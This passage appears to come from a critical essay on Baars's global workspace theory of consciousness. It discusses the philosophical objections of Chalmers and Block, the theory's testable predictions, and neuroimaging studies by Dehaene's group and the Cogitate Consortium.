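The 1988 book has a similar difficulty, which Baars calls the Threshold Paradox. A message needs the support of other processors to stay in the workspace, but they can support it only after it has been broadcast to them. One of his two solutions is a series of workspaces with larger and larger audiences. The other is to broadcast every candidate message too briefly for the person to report it. The second solution leaves it unclear whether people are briefly conscious of the losing candidates and then forget them, or are never conscious of them. The theater's lack of a central spectator does not help to decide between these possibilities.

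### Access and experience

Other philosophers accepted that the theory might explain how information becomes widely available, but doubted that this explains experience. David Chalmers discussed Baars's theory in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), where he distinguished the "easy" problems, such as how the brain integrates information and reports on its own states, from the "hard" problem of why any of this comes with experience. Even if Baars is right that people experience whatever is globally accessible, one can still ask why accessible information should feel like anything.

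Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, drew a related distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, or what it is like to be in a state, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Block's main example was blindsight. Patients do not spontaneously use information from the blind part of their visual field, and some researchers concluded that experience is what enables people to use information. Block argued that these patients lack both experience and access, so access alone may serve that function.

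That argument applies to Baars's matched pairs, which cannot separate experience from the ability to report it and so cannot show which of the two accompanies broadcasting. In a commentary on Block's article, Baars argued that the evidence shows that phenomenal and access consciousness are the same thing.

Baars answers this kind of objection in section 1.2.7 of the book, written before either philosopher's article. He imagines a skeptic who suspects him of studying only things that happen to accompany consciousness. He replies that science never delivers a final understanding of "the thing itself", and that some core of subjectivity may always remain unexplained. Physicists made progress on gravity long before they had a deep account of it, and they are still working on one. If something looks, acts and tastes like a rabbit, scientists presume that it is a rabbit. Baars argues that, in the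 same way, whatever satisfies all the evidence about conscious experience is as close to it as anyone can currently get.

This is a good reply to someone who doubts that the theory is about consciousness at all, but Chalmers could grant that the contents of the workspace and of experience always coincide and still ask why they do. Replying to Chalmers, Baars accepted that global availability belongs to the "easy" part. He proposed that subjectivity is the sense of an observing self, which is distinct from the contents it observes. As evidence that the two depend on each other, he cited people with multiple personality disorder or psychogenic fugue (a sudden loss of identity), who report "time loss" for the periods when their usual self was absent. Those reports could equally reflect a loss of memory. And if the observing self is one more brain system that receives and interprets information,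 Chalmers can ask the same question about it.

Dennett argued in 2001 that the abilities critics dismiss as "merely functional" are the ones consciousness was supposed to provide. Whether the theory leaves out something essential depends on an older dispute about whether explaining everything a conscious mind can do would also explain experience. Baars did not settle that dispute in 1988, and said he was aiming for a reasonable theory rather than an ultimate one.

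### Could any result count against it?

Bridgeman hoped that Baars or others would go on to make falsifiable predictions, but section 2.7 of the book already contains several. Among them are:

- People cannot process new combinations of words unconsciously, though they can process familiar ones.
- If people learn to fire a single motor unit steadily, about five times a second, any other conscious task will disturb the rhythm, unless the control has become automatic.
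- If the experimenter delays the click that tells people their motor unit has fired, they will be able to learn control only up to a delay of about 100 milliseconds.
- People will notice two errors in the same conscious material as quickly as one, because separate processors check for them in parallel.

The third prediction is the boldest because it gives a specific number. If people could learn with a delay of 300 milliseconds, the estimate of a 100-millisecond cycle would be in doubt. The theory as a whole might survive, since Baars also says that unconscious contexts connect events too far apart for a single cycle. He also leaves several basic questions open, including whether the workspace can ever hold more than one message. Individual predictions can therefore fail without refuting the theory. This is common in science, but it makes Bridgeman's complaint understandable.

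In 2002 Baars listed seven predictions that he said had been controversial twenty years earlier and had since gained support. He held that conscious perception gives access to widespread parts of the brain, while unconscious processing of input stays in sensory regions. He also held that people need consciousness to understand new information, use working memory, learn in many different ways and control their actions voluntarily. The last two link consciousness with selective attention and with the self. The prediction about new information continues the 1988 one about word combinations, and Baars reported that attempts to show such effects with subliminal words had failed too. Several of the others are so broad that it is hard to say what would refute them.

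The prediction about widespread access is more specific, and some of the evidence he cited for it fits only partly. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture and people see only one at a time. Giulio Tononi and colleagues made the pictures flicker at different rates so they could trace the brain's response to each. The picture people saw produced a response 50 to 80 percent stronger in many recording channels, but the unseen picture also produced widespread activity, including outside the visual cortex. This suggests a difference of degree, whereas under the prediction, unconscious input would stay in sensory regions.

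### The neuronal workspace and two experiments

From the late 1990s, Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues developed the workspace into a more detailed theory of the brain. In his 2011 preface, Baars calls their global neuronal workspace a brain interpretation of his theory and credits them with advances in computer models of neural networks and in brain-imaging experiments. They looked for the workspace mainly in cortical neurons whose long fibers connect distant regions, especially in the prefrontal and parietal areas. In 1988 Baars had mentioned such fibers only as a possible addition to the reticular-thalamic system. Dehaene and colleagues also proposed that a stimulus becomes conscious through "ignition", a sudden burst of activity across these regions that then sustains itself.

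Dehaene and colleagues (2001), in *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming*, used fMRI to compare words that people could see with the same words hidden by masks, each shown for about 30 milliseconds. In the 15 people scanned, visible words activated visual, parietal and prefrontal areas. Masked words produced activity mainly in visual areas and none that the researchers could detect in parietal or prefrontal cortex. Masked words still reduced the brain's response when the same word appeared visibly straight afterwards. In one visual area this happened even when the word changed between upper and lower case, so the brain had identified the letters unconsciously.

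This was much better evidence than John's cats had provided, because people could say what they saw and the words were the same in both conditions. It fits Baars's view that a specialized processor can work unconsciously, while a conscious message spreads further. However, visible words already produced about twelve times as much activity as masked ones in the left fusiform gyrus, a visual area involved in reading, and that stronger signal could explain the wider spread. People could also report only the visible words, so some of the frontal activity may have come from preparing a report. Activity in parietal and prefrontal cortex is also far from showing that a message reaches every processor.

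The Cogitate Consortium (2025) compared the neuronal workspace with integrated information theory in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another and locates it mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the experiment and on what each theory predicted. The researchers measured brain activity in 256 people with fMRI, magnetoencephalography (which detects the magnetic fields that neurons produce) or electrodes inside the skull. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while watching for a few target images. Most images were not targets, which reduced the influence of preparing a response.

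The results went partly against both theories. The researchers could tell from activity in the inferior frontal cortex what category of image someone was seeing, as the neuronal theory predicted. They also found synchronized activity between frontal and early visual areas that depended on the image. But the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some other things people could plainly see, such as which way a face was turned. The neuronal theory also predicted a second ignition when the image disappeared, because the content of consciousness changes then. The researchers generally did not find one. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronization within the back of the cortex, and they did not find that either.

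These findings count against specific claims of the neuronal theory but bear only indirectly on the 1988 book. Baars did not place the workspace in the prefrontal cortex or predict an ignition there, and he regarded broadcasting as only one of several conditions for consciousness. The missing response at the end of the image is still a problem for his theory. Because the images lasted for unpredictable lengths of time, their disappearance was informative, and anyone who consciously noticed it should have had a new message to broadcast. But the task did not require people to notice it, and the book does not say where in the brain that broadcast would appear. All the images were also clearly visible, so the experiment lacked the comparison between conscious and unconscious processing on which Baars had built his theory.
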